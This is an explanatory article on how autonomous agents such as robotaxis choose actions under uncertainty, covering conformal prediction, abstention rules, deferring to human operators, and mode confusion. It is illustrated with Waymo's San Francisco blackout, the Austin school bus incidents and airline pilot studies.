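Weaving police lights can signal a rolling roadblock, in which police cars zigzag across a freeway to slow the traffic behind them. In November 2026 a Waymo car tried to pass one and drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. Hogan argues in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With* that driving software can't always interpret unfamiliar situations, whereas a human driver who had never seen a roadblock would hang back. This is plausible, but the car could instead have recognised the police correctly and chosen a bad way around them.

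### Why an average guarantee is not enough

A designer who can't trust individual probabilities may settle for a guarantee about overall results, such as "the script the agent chooses works at least 95% of the time", but an agent can meet that target even if one of its scripts constantly fails.

| Script | Runs in 10,000 | Failure rate | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 9,500 | 3% | 285 |
| Rare | 500 | 40% | 200 |
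| Both | 10,000 | 4.85% | 485 |

The agent succeeds 95.15% of the time, even though its rare script fails in two runs out of five. If the common script never failed, the rare one could fail every time and the agent would still reach 95%. Rare scripts are often for emergencies, so their failures may also do the most harm.

### Decision calibration

*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) explains that if forecasts are calibrated in the ordinary sense, an agent gets the lowest average loss it can get from them by treating each one as correct and picking the script with the lowest expected loss. But calibration is demanding when there are many labels, because it has to hold for every list of probabilities the classifier might give. With ten labels, there are 92,378 possible lists even after rounding each probability to the nearest 10%,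 and most would come up too rarely to check.

Decision calibration asks for less. It groups cases by the script the agent runs and requires the forecasts to be right on average within each group. For every script a and state j,

average of P(j | x) over the cases where the agent runs a = frequency of j in those cases.

An agent with four scripts has only four groups to check, however many labels it has. The overconfident car fails this test because, in the cases where it pulls over, its average forecast that someone is trapped is 0.05%, but someone is trapped in 0.5% of them.

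An agent that passes this test can't lower its average loss by always replacing one script with another, such as staying put whenever it would have pulled over. It pulls over only when it calculates that staying put would have at least as high an expected loss. Each script's expected loss is a sum of probabilities multiplied by fixed losses, so if the probabilities are right on average across the cases where the agent pulls over, the expected losses of both scripts are right on average too. Pulling over is therefore at least as good as staying put, on average, in those cases.

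The forecasts may still be too low at night and too high by day, as long as the errors cancel out within the group. Changing the cost matrix also changes which cases fall into which group, so the designer has to check again. Decision calibration is about average cost, but Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* that an agent trying to avoid bad outcomes with high probability needs a different kind of assurance.

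### Building a prediction set

Conformal prediction produces a set of labels, called a prediction set, rather than a single label or a list of probabilities. The set contains the true label with a chosen probability 1 − α. The classifier can be any model, and its probabilities don't have to be calibrated.

1. Set aside n cases with known labels that played no part in training. These are the calibration cases.
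2. Give each one a score of 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigned to its true label. A high score means the truth surprised the classifier.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and find the one in position k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new case, put every label with a probability of at least 1 − q into the set.

With 199 calibration cases and α = 5%, k is 190. If the 190th score is 0.93, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 7%. In the earlier electric car example, where the probabilities were 90% for a side impact, 2% for a person underneath and 8% for a battery fire, the set contains the side impact and the fire. With α = 1%, k is 198. If the 198th score is 0.985, the cutoff is 1.5% and the set contains all three labels.

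The method works because, if the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 positions among theirs. The chance that it falls in the first k positions is therefore at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. Whenever it does, the set contains the true label.

### The max-min rule

The agent still needs a way to get from a set of labels to one script. The max-min rule looks at the worst outcome each script could have over the labels in the set, and chooses the script whose worst outcome is best. If u(a, y) is the utility of script a in state y, meaning how good the outcome is, and C(x) is the prediction set, the rule is

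a(x) = argmaxₐ min u(a, y), with the minimum taken over y in C(x).

With costs instead of utilities, the agent picks the script with the lowest maximum cost. The table applies this rule to the electric car, using its earlier cost matrix.

| Labels in the set | Worst cost of pulling over | Worst cost of staying put | Worst cost of evacuating | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side impact | 0 | 1 | 5 | Pull over |
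| Side impact, person | 1,000 | 1 | 5 | Stay put |
| Side impact, fire | 100 | 300 | 5 | Evacuate |
| All three | 1,000 | 300 | 5 | Evacuate |

Kiyani and colleagues prove that this approach suits a particular kind of risk-averse agent. The agent wants a floor under its results, a number ν(x) for each case such that

P(u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

and it wants that floor to be as high as possible on average. In finance, a floor of this kind is known as value at risk.

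Whenever the true label is in the set, a script's outcome is at least as good as its worst outcome over the set. The true label is in the set with probability 1 − α, so that worst outcome is a lower bound that holds with that probability. The max-min rule picks the script with the highest lower bound. Kiyani and colleagues prove that no rule gives a better worst-case guarantee to an agent that knows only that its sets have the promised coverage. They also show that the best possible policy for such an agent always consists of a suitably designed set followed by the max-min rule. Such an agent therefore loses nothing by receiving a set instead of a full posterior.

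Kiyani and colleagues find that the best sets of labels depend on the utilities, and that the recipe above, which keeps every label over some cutoff, doesn't always produce them. Their algorithm, Risk-Averse Calibration (RAC), uses the utilities to build its sets.

The proof depends on an assumption about what the agent wants, and a floor that holds 95% of the time does not limit how bad outcomes can be the other 5% of the time. Suppose the electric car assigns 97% to a side impact, 2% to a person underneath and 1% to a fire. With a cutoff of 7%, the set contains only the side impact, so the car pulls over, with an expected loss of 21. The expected loss from staying put was 3.97. The guarantee still holds because pulling over goes wrong in only 3% of such cases, but in 2% the car drags a person along the road. If a danger should change the decision at a probability of 0.1%, the designer needs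 an α of about 0.1% for the set to protect against it.

### A guarantee for each script

RAC's guarantee is an average over all cases, so one rare script can still fail far more often than the target allows. In June 2026 Zhu and colleagues published a version that holds for each script separately. For every script a, it requires

P(u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X) | a(X) = a) ≥ 1 − α.

In the earlier table, the common script would pass at α = 5% and the rare one would fail. But the groups aren't fixed in advance. Making the sets larger for one script can change which script the max-min rule chooses, which moves cases between groups and changes both groups' failure rates.

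Zhu and colleagues deal with this by giving each script its own number, which controls how much weight coverage gets relative to utility. For a new case, the algorithm tries each possible label in turn, adding the case to the calibration data as if that label were true. It then works out which script every case would get and how often the sets for each script contain the true label. If a script's coverage is below 95%, the algorithm raises that script's number, which makes its sets more cautious, and it lowers the number if coverage is above 95%. It repeats these steps until the numbers settle. The label goes into the final set if the set built with the fitted numbers includes it. The max-min rule then uses the final set to pick the script.

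The main test used chest X-rays labelled normal, pneumonia, COVID-19 or lung opacity. The possible actions were to do nothing, give antibiotics, quarantine the patient or order more tests. ChatGPT generated the utilities, which run from 0 to 10. The table compares the new method with RAC and with an agent that recalibrates its forecasts and maximises expected utility, all at α = 5%.

| Action chosen | Per-action method | RAC | Expected utility |
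|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 4.87% | 30.94% | 44.45% |
| Antibiotics | 1.11% | 0.68% | 1.82% |
| Quarantine | 2.72% | 0% | 0% |
| More tests | 91.31% | 68.38% | 53.73% |

The new method made critical errors, meaning choices with a very bad outcome, in 0.35% of cases, compared with 3.99% for RAC. When Zhu and colleagues increased the number of available actions to as many as ten, the new method's critical error rate stayed at or below 0.35%.

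For one rare action that Zhu and colleagues examined closely, the sets contained the truth 92.7% of the time, which was better than RAC's 87.1% but short of the 95% target. The shortfall might be due to chance. It might also come from the fitting, because the proof assumes that the algorithm finds the exact optimum, but the experiment stopped it after at most 300 steps.

The second dataset was MovieLens, which contains film ratings from 1 to 5. Recommending a film gives the agent a utility of the rating minus 3, and not recommending it gives 0. Under the max-min rule, the agent gains from recommending only if every rating in the set is 4 or 5. Only the new method met the 95% target for both actions, and its average utility stayed within 5% of RAC's. Because a bad recommendation does little harm, this experiment tests the statistics more than safety.

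### Why the method can be too cautious

The X-ray agent ordered more tests for 91% of patients because of how its utilities were set. Testing scores at least 4 whatever the patient has, while every other action scores 3 or less for at least one condition. Testing is the agent's choice for every possible set of two or more labels, so it can treat a patient or send one home only when the set contains a single label. Its sets contained 3.37 of the four labels on average.

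Zhu and colleagues argue that the method isn't excessively conservative, because its sets are only 3.7% larger than RAC's. The agent's actions are a better measure, and they became much more cautious. An agent that ordered tests for everyone would never score below 4 and would make hardly any critical errors, so a low error rate alone doesn't show that the method is useful. The reported set sizes are also hard to reconcile with the actions. RAC chose something other than tests for 31.6% of patients, which requires one-label sets. Even if every other set contained all four labels, the average size would be 3.05, but the paper reports 3.25.

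The caution comes partly from the max-min rule, which treats a label with a 2% probability the same as one with 90% once both are in the set. It also comes from the per-action guarantee. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a default action is fairly good in every state, while a specialised one is excellent for a few easy cases and poor otherwise. An ideal policy would use the specialised action only for the easy cases. Their method has to certify that action over all the cases its sets assign to it, including borderline ones. Those cases can force the method to enlarge the sets or fall back on the default. They prove that their sets always yield a policy that meets the guarantee, but not that it is the best such policy.

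### New cases and scarce data

All these guarantees assume that new cases resemble the calibration cases. The formal condition is exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the cases is equally likely. Suppose a car's prediction sets contain the truth 97% of the time by day and 77% at night, and 90% of its calibration cases come from daytime, so overall coverage is 95%. If the company moves the car to a service where half the trips are at night, coverage drops to 87%, although neither the car nor the method has changed.

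The guarantee also breaks for scenes outside the label set, because no prediction set can contain a label the classifier doesn't have. If 1% of new cases are of kinds that never appeared in the calibration data, coverage can fall by up to one percentage point, and those cases may well be the dangerous ones.

Strict guarantees also require a lot of data. In the recipe above, position k exists only if n is at least 1/α − 1, which requires 19 calibration cases for α = 5% and 999 for α = 0.1%. With fewer, the set has to include every label. To apply the 0.1% standard separately to a script that runs 5% of the time, the designer would need about 20,000 cases. The X-ray experiment had about 2,100 calibration images, of which only about 58 would have led to quarantine. Zhu and colleagues also prove an upper limit on each action's coverage, which is meant to show that the method isn't wasteful. For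 quarantine, that limit is about 102%, which is uninformative because coverage can't exceed 100%.

Testing a finished system runs into the same problem. If the true error rate is 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 3,000 trials. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about that many trials without an error. A single error raises the requirement to about 4,700. If the claim is about collisions that trap someone, and 1 collision in 200 does, 3,000 trials would take about 600,000 collisions.

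The trials also have to be independent, and cars that share software tend to make the same mistake in the same place. Seven Waymo cars entered closed lanes in the Bay Area on a single day in May. Similarly, 3,000 safe trips past one set of cones are only weak evidence that the cars will handle another set safely. A company can stage thousands of varied closures on a test track or in simulation, but it has to show that they resemble real ones.

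## When should the agent hold back, look again or ask a person?

Sometimes no script is safe enough to run on the evidence the agent has. The agent can then hold back, take another reading or ask a person. Each option takes time, and the person can be wrong too, so the agent should choose one only if its expected loss is lower than that of acting at once.

### Chow's rule

A classifier with a reject option is free to give no label. In 1970 C. K. Chow, a pattern-recognition researcher, worked out when it should do so. Suppose a wrong label costs 1, a correct one costs nothing and abstaining costs r. If the most likely label has probability P, the chance that it is wrong is 1 − P, which is also its expected cost. The classifier should therefore abstain when

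1 − P > r, or equivalently P < 1 − r.

If a wrong label carries a penalty of 1 and abstaining carries a penalty r of 0.2, the classifier should give a label only when P, the probability that the label is correct, is above 80%. In 100 cases where P is 70%, giving a label every time would produce about 30 errors and a total penalty of about 30, compared with 20 for abstaining. In 100 cases where P is 90%, the penalty for giving a label every time would fall to about 10, while abstaining would still total 20.

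With only two labels, the more likely one has a probability of at least 50%. So if the penalty is 1 for a wrong label and 0.5 or more for abstaining, the classifier should never abstain, however unsure it is.

Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, set out the rule for any cost matrix. The agent finds the option with the lowest expected cost and abstains if even that cost is above r. The collision car from the earlier sections could wait 30 seconds, at a cost of 0.05, to find out whether anyone is trapped underneath. If p is the chance that someone is there, pulling over has an expected cost of 1,000p and staying put has one of 1 − p. Both are above 0.05 when

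0.005% < p < 95%,

so the car should wait anywhere in that range.

A car that applied the 80% rule to its labels would wait only when p was between 20% and 80%, and it would pull over when p was 5%.

The electric car also passes the 80% test, with a 90% probability of a side impact. But its best script, evacuation, has an expected loss of 4.6, so the agent should wait if waiting has a lower expected loss. It may not if the battery is on fire.

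### Setting the cost of abstaining

Designers may find it hard to put a number on r, for instance when errors injure people and abstentions use up staff time. Franc and colleagues analyse two methods that don't require r. A designer can cap the average loss from errors among the cases the agent decides, and have it decide as many as possible within that cap. Or the designer can fix the share of cases the agent must decide, and minimise the errors among them.

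Suppose an agent has 1,000 cases. Its risk of error is 1% in 700 of them, 10% in 200 and 40% in the other 100. If staff can handle only 100 cases, the agent should hand the 100 riskiest to them. It will make about 27 errors in the other 900, or 3%. Capping the error rate at 3% would give the same division, as would setting r anywhere between 0.1 and 0.4.

Franc and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Each method ranks cases by expected cost and abstains on those above a cutoff, choosing at random if necessary for cases exactly at it. A company that hires enough staff for 100 cases has therefore set a rough cost for each abstention.

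### Unclear scenes and unfamiliar ones

Chow's rule deals with doubt about which of the classifier's labels applies. It can miss a scene that fits none of them, as in this example, where people and plastic bags are equally common.

| Reading | Chance if it is a person | Chance if it is a bag | Posterior for a person | Overall chance of the reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred pale shape | 10% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
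| Shape unlike anything in training | 0.0099% | 0.0001% | 99% | 0.005% |

With r at 0.2, the classifier abstains on the blurred shape but labels the strange one a person. To catch the strange one, the agent must separately test how unusual the reading is under all its labels together, for example by abstaining when the last column is below 0.1%. Real camera images all differ slightly, so even an ordinary one has a tiny probability. Designers therefore usually check whether a summary of the image, such as its distance from the nearest training examples, is within its normal range.

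The agent should also respond differently to the two kinds of doubt. Another reading from closer up may well show whether the blurred shape is a person. If the agent rereads the strange shape, it will probably get 99% again, so it should run a cautious script or ask someone.

### Is another look worth the delay?

Another reading is useful only if some possible result would change what the agent does. Its value is the drop in expected cost it can be expected to bring:

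V = min L(i) − average over possible readings of min L(i | reading),

where L(i) is the expected cost of script i. The agent should look again if V is greater than the cost of the delay.

The collision car is now at a crossing where 1 impact in 50 traps someone. As before, its detector finds 90% of trapped people and has a 5% false alarm rate. We assume that each further reading adds a delay that counts as a loss of 0.05, and that errors are independent between readings.

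| Negative readings so far | Chance that someone is trapped | Best script now | Its expected cost | Value of one more reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21% | Stay put | 0.998 | 0.734 |
| 2 | 0.023% | Pull over | 0.226 | 0.153 |
| 3 | 0.0024% | Pull over | 0.024 | 0 |

The car should look again after each of the first two negative readings, but not after the third. At that point, even an alarm would raise the risk to only 0.04%, below the 0.1% threshold for staying put, so a fourth reading alone would not change the decision. Two alarms in a row would change it, but allowing for that possibility gains only 0.017, which is less than the penalty for taking one reading.

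The standard model of repeated looking is the sequential test that the statistician Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War. After each reading, the agent updates a running product,

Λ = product of P(reading | someone) / P(reading | nobody).

It stops and concludes that someone is there if Λ reaches an upper bound A, stops and concludes that nobody is there if Λ falls to a lower bound B, and otherwise takes another reading. If α is the acceptable rate of false alarms and β the acceptable rate of misses, the bounds are approximately

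A = (1 − β)/α and B = β/(1 − α).

With α at 5% and β at 2%, A is 19.6 and B is 0.021. An alarm from the car's detector multiplies Λ by 18, so one alarm is not quite enough to reach A. A negative reading multiplies it by 0.105, so two in a row bring it down to 0.011, which is below B, and the test ends. If nobody is there, the test ends after two readings about 90% of the time, and it continues only when the readings conflict. In 1948 Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer readings on average, whichever state is true.

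The proof assumes that the readings are independent and that the thing being measured isn't changing. A lidar that misses a trapped person because a wheel is in the way will miss them again from the same position, so a car that updated on both readings would count the same evidence twice. A reading from a different sensor usually adds more information than a repeat from the same one.

Delay is also a bigger problem for a moving vehicle. Slowing down while looking is often better than driving on or stopping, because a shuttle that halves its speed can take twice as many readings over the same stretch of road.

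### Stopping is also a script

A car in traffic still has to do something when its classifier abstains from labelling a case. It runs a fallback script, which is often to stop in place. The loss from abstaining is then the loss from being stationary at that spot. The losses in this table are invented, with a wrong label assigned a loss of 1.

| Where the car would stop | Cost of stopping | Confidence needed to continue |
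|---|---|---|
| Parking bay | 0.05 | 95% |
| Traffic lane | 0.2 | 80% |
| Middle of a junction | 0.4 | 60% |

A car that used the same 80% confidence threshold everywhere would leave a parking bay too soon and stop too readily in a junction. Stopping on a railway crossing may be worse than most mistakes. The designer can avoid much of this problem by having the car resolve uncertain classifications before it enters a place where it shouldn't stop.

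The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith has argued for four years that the industry's term "minimal risk condition" needs a minimum standard, so that not every halt counts as one. His *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* says that a car arguably belongs in level 3 of the standard scale of driving automation if it pauses in an active lane, in a way no human driver would, while it waits for remote help. Level 3 systems depend on a human who is ready to take over. Waymo classes its system as level 4, which means it has to reach a safe stop without help.

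Pulling over has a similar weakness as a fallback. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, several robotaxi companies often have a car pull off the road if it can't reach remote staff in time. The report points out that this assumes the car can pull over safely without the guidance it was trying to get.

### Asking a person who can also be wrong

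An agent deciding whether to escalate, or hand the decision to a person, should account for the mistakes that person might make, even though escalation is sometimes treated as the safe choice. In "learning to defer", a system learns both to predict and to decide when a person should predict instead. Early papers on this include those by Madras and colleagues in 2018 and by Mozannar and Sontag in 2020.

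Let e be the agent's chance of choosing wrongly, h the person's, W the cost of a wrong action and c the cost of asking. Acting alone has an expected cost of We, and asking has one of c + Wh. The agent should ask when

e > h + c/W.

Suppose a wrong action carries a loss of 100, asking a person carries a loss of 1, and the person errs 2% of the time. The expected loss from asking is then 1 + 0.02 × 100 = 3, so the agent should ask only if its own risk of error is above 3%. If waiting in a queue adds a loss of 10, the expected loss from asking rises to 13, and the agent should act alone up to a 13% risk of error.

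The person's average error rate can be misleading, because the agent doesn't ask about average cases. Suppose staff see only a video feed, and the camera has glare in 7% of cases.

| Case | Agent's error rate | Person's error rate | Cost of acting alone | Cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view | 4% | 1% | 4 | 2 |
| Glare | 10% | 15% | 10 | 16 |

The agent should ask the person about the clear views and decide the glare cases itself, even though it is less sure of those. Under the simple rule, it would ask in both cases, because the person errs about 2% of the time overall. To learn which cases the agent should ask about, the designer needs records of how well people do on each kind.

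A queue also makes the cost of asking change from minute to minute. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study a language model that can answer a query itself or send it to human experts. They prove that the best policy compares the expected cost of the model's errors with the marginal cost of deferring, which includes the extra delay that one more request causes in the future. In their model, if staff finish a request in any given minute with probability μ and each waiting request costs k per minute, clearing a queue of b requests costs

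D(b) = k b(b + 1) / (2μ).

With k at 1 and μ at 0.5, the total cost is 30 for clearing five requests and 110 for clearing ten. A request that joins four others adds 10, which is the delay cost in the example above. A request that joins 19 others adds 40, and the agent should then act alone if the risk is no more than 43%. The experts in this model never err, so the person's 2% error rate is added separately.

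An agent that learns when to ask finds out whether it was right only when it asks. If it overestimates its accuracy on some kind of case, it stops asking about those cases and never gets the feedback that would correct it. The algorithm that Saketos and colleagues propose avoids this by starting from a pessimistic estimate. With their setting for 50,000 queries, it estimates accuracy at only 27% after ten correct answers out of ten, and at 88% after 100 out of 100. If the agent could act alone only once this estimate reached 97%, it would first need 434 correct reviewed answers in a row.

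In tests of the algorithm on medical exam questions with a small Qwen model, taking the queue into account made no difference when experts cleared every request before the next one arrived. It was essential for keeping costs low when requests piled up.

Asking also does no good if the agent acts before the answer arrives, as the Cruise car did when it began its pullover before remote staff had connected. Waymo has a similar arrangement. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), the company wrote that an alert to confirm a collision should reach its staff in about a tenth of a second, and that its cars will pull over with or without that confirmation. Waymo doesn't mention in the letter any check for a person under the car before it moves.

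### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars had a suitable script, which was to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm the choice. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests. A backlog formed, and in some cases the delayed answers added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

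Waymo hasn't published how many requests its cars made or how long they waited, so this example of how such a backlog forms uses invented numbers. Suppose 20 remote staff serve 800 cars and each answer takes half a minute, so the staff can give 40 answers a minute. That is 40 cars per staff member, close to Waymo's actual ratio two months later, when it had about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 vehicles, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). A car that sends a request stops until it gets an answer.

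| Driving time between questions | Requests per minute at first | Typical wait | Cars stopped at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 13 | Half a minute | 7 |
| 30 minutes | 27 | Half a minute | 13 |
| 10 minutes | 80 | 10 minutes | 400 |
| 5 minutes | 160 | 15 minutes | 600 |

Doubling each car's questions from one an hour to two has no noticeable effect, but at six an hour half the fleet is stopped. Each car alternates between driving for T minutes and waiting for w minutes, so 800 cars make 800/(T + w) requests a minute. The staff can answer at most 40 a minute, so T + w must be at least 20. If each car has a question after every 10 minutes of driving, the average wait must grow to 10 minutes. The queue would build quickly, with about 250 cars stopped after ten minutes and 380 after half an hour.

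The staff in this example had plenty of spare capacity on an ordinary day, when cars met hard-to-classify scenes at different times. A blackout makes the same kind of scene hard for every car to classify at once, so a company that staffs for average demand will have too few people to help.

Waymo's cars probably made this worse by habitually asking for help they didn't strictly need. According to the company's letter to Markey, a car may contact staff about an ambiguous situation even when it "can confidently proceed", and it resolves the vast majority of its requests itself before anyone answers. An unnecessary question does almost no harm when staff are free, but it can delay the answer to a necessary one when there is a queue.

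Writing soon after the jam, Smith offered other explanations, which he labelled speculation. The cars might have lost their wireless connection or rejected every suggestion the staff made. He also suspected that the queue was poorly managed, a problem he had seen elsewhere in the industry. Waymo's account supports a backlog but doesn't rule out the other explanations. Smith also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in images of the jam. Staff can then free more cars by answering the one at the front first, but a system that treats each request separately won't prioritise that car.

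In the example, doubling the staff, halving the number of questions or withdrawing half the cars would each let the staff just about keep up. Waymo withdrew cars on the day, when it paused its service and told its cars to pull over and park before returning to their depots in waves. Another robotaxi company, Zoox, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and will reduce the number of available cars if necessary.

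Waymo's longer-term change was to have its cars request confirmation less often. It had introduced the requests as a precaution early in its deployment. After the blackout, it began sending all its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This makes sense because hundreds of cars can use the same report that a district has lost power, instead of each requesting confirmation. But a wrong report could mislead them all, so each car still needs to check every junction it reaches.

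### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. According to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent a prompt to remote staff: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A staff member in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

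Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved. The car was already running the right script when it sent its question, and the answer made it switch to the wrong one.

The earlier formula can show why asking was a poor choice. Suppose passing a loading bus carries a loss of 1,000, waiting needlessly carries a loss of 1, and the car is 90% sure that the signals are active. Waiting has an expected loss of 0.1. If the car asks a person and obeys the answer, and the person is wrong 2% of the time, the expected loss is about 18. Asking and obeying would be better than waiting only if the person made fewer than one mistake in about 9,000 answers.

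The car could instead treat the answer as one more piece of evidence. By Bayes' rule, a "No" from a person who is right 98% of the time would reduce the chance of active signals from 90% to

(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) = 15.5%,

which is still far too high to drive on. It would take three independent answers of "No" to bring the chance below 0.1%, and people looking at the same video are not independent. Since one answer couldn't properly have changed the action, the car had little reason to ask. Waiting for the bus to retract its stop arms would have settled the matter.

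The NTSB hasn't reported the car's confidence in its classification, or why the agent got it wrong. Markey's office asked whether the agent had seen an outdated image, but the bus's signals seem to have been on throughout the car's stop, so an image a second or two old should have shown them too. It also asked whether the agent had a US driving licence. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and need only a local licence, but this agent was in Michigan.

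Every company that replied to the senator claimed that its cars would ignore dangerous advice, but his office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this. That is only one case, and nobody outside the companies can calculate a failure rate because none of them would disclose how often remote staff step in. A car's ability to catch bad advice may depend on the kind of advice. Waymo's letter gives the example of a car waiting to follow a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. A car can check a suggested route against what its sensors detect, but it has less to check an answer against when it asked staff how to interpret the sensor data.

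### The federal inquiries

The Austin case came after months of similar incidents. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2025 after a media report from Atlanta (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The report described a Waymo car that stopped for a school bus on 22 September, then drove around the front of it near children who were getting off.

By late November the Austin school district had documented 19 incidents and asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school. In an email from NHTSA, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked the company whether it would comply. Waymo refused, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*. On 3 December NHTSA requested details of how the cars and the remote staff decide whether to pass a stopped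 bus (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025).

A week later Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles. Its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), describes a wrong label that the software applied without human involvement. The software has a script for getting out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A release that reached most cars in mid-September changed how the software predicted other vehicles' behaviour. The software in some cars that had stopped for a school bus then wrongly classified them as impeding it, or another priority vehicle, and the cars drove on. Waymo knew of 12 citations connected with the fault and no collisions.

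Between 5 and 17 November 2025, Waymo installed an update that stopped its cars from putting the "don't impede" script ahead of waiting for the bus. This change could not have prevented the January case, which happened almost two months later, because the wrong label in that case came from a person.

The NTSB, which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate, opened its own inquiry in January 2026. By then the district had counted about two dozen incidents, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, replied that none had involved a collision and that he was confident the cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. The five other vehicles that passed the bus on East Oltorf Street show that human drivers do this too, but not how often either group does it. The NTSB later added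 another Austin incident, from 25 March.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its preliminary evaluation of 2,895 Waymo vehicles and opened a recall query, RQ26006, which examines whether an earlier remedy worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the regulator had identified happened after Waymo said its software update was complete. The regulator will also look for the causes of these later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which draws on the regulator's filing, says the regulator has kept the total number of incidents confidential.

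The update could have helped a good deal without solving the problem, even though most of the incidents came after it was complete. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months by then, and nearly a year passed before the query. If there had been 10 incidents before the update was complete and 15 after, 60% would have come afterwards, yet the monthly rate would have fallen from about 5 to 1.3.

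Waymo says in its defence that it has received no citations since March. That is consistent with an improvement, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a car gets a citation only if somebody records the violation and pursues it.

The NTSB's investigation was still open in mid-November 2026. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would put it in 2027 or early 2028.

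## How do people lose track of which script is running?

A driver or remote operator who steps in needs to know what the machine is already doing. A mode is a state that determines how a machine behaves and responds to its operator's inputs, so an agent that changes scripts also changes modes. Mode confusion occurs when a person believes the machine is in a different mode from the one it is actually in.

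Losing track of which script is running can lead to a mode error, an action that would be right in the mode the person assumes but is wrong in the actual one. Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, give the example of a remote control that works both a television and a video recorder. Someone who starts a film and then presses "mute" gets no response, because the remote is still in its video mode. Mode awareness, the ability to avoid such mistakes, includes knowing the machine's present mode and anticipating what it will do next.

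Anticipation matters because many machines also make indirect mode changes, which the operator did not command. In 2007 a Boeing 737 was turning to an assigned heading when it hit turbulence from another aircraft, and the autoflight system switched to a mode that did not stop the turn at that heading. *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) reports that neither pilot noticed until air traffic control corrected them, and that the aircraft went about 70 degrees off course.

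A script triggered by a classifier is also an indirect change, because it starts when the label changes, even if the operator has done nothing. It is harder to anticipate than most changes in a cockpit, such as a mode change that a pilot can learn to expect at 64 knots, because nobody can memorise when a neural network's probability will cross a threshold.

Mode confusion is separate from the fault discussed in earlier sections, where the machine is in the wrong mode for the situation. The table shows how the two can combine when a shuttle bus meets a person on the road.

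| | Operator knows the mode | Operator is mistaken about the mode |
|---|---|---|
| Shuttle has stopped for the person | Operator leaves it alone | Operator thinks it has stalled and tells it to drive on |
| Shuttle has labelled the person a bag and is driving on | Operator can see the mistake and stop it | Operator thinks it is braking and does nothing |

A better mode display helps with the mistakes in the right-hand column, but it doesn't correct the shuttle's label. It also wouldn't have helped the remote agent in Austin, who was wrong about the school bus, not the car's mode.

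### What airline pilots missed

In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) report a survey sent to 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline. Of the 135 who replied, about two-thirds agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes or features they didn't understand. The pilots described 28 surprises from uncommanded mode changes. In the most common kind, an aircraft holding a chosen rate of climb or descent switched modes by itself to protect its airspeed.

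Pilots with a surprise to report may have been more likely to reply, so the simulator study that followed is better evidence. Twenty pilots each flew a one-hour route from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a 737-300 trainer, with an instructor acting as co-pilot and air traffic controller. Fourteen had flown highly automated aircraft for an average of 1,011 hours, and the other six were finishing their training on the 737-300. Sarter and Woods included events in the flight to reveal what the pilots expected the automation to do.

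| Task | Result among 20 pilots |
|---|---|
| Explain how to abandon a takeoff at 40 knots | 4 included disconnecting the automatic throttle |
| Predict the two main mode indications during takeoff | 5 predicted both, 12 one and 3 neither |
| Say when the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 5 knew the altitude |
| Name ways to leave the approach mode once it has locked on | 3 knew all three ways, 7 knew none |
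| Activate a mode after entering new targets | 7 forgot at least once |

The takeoff answers show how a mode error could cause an accident. Below 64 knots, if a pilot pulls the levers back without disconnecting the automatic throttle, it raises the power again. Sixteen pilots left out that step, and only three of them realised their mistake when asked about it directly. One of the four who included it didn't know why it mattered.

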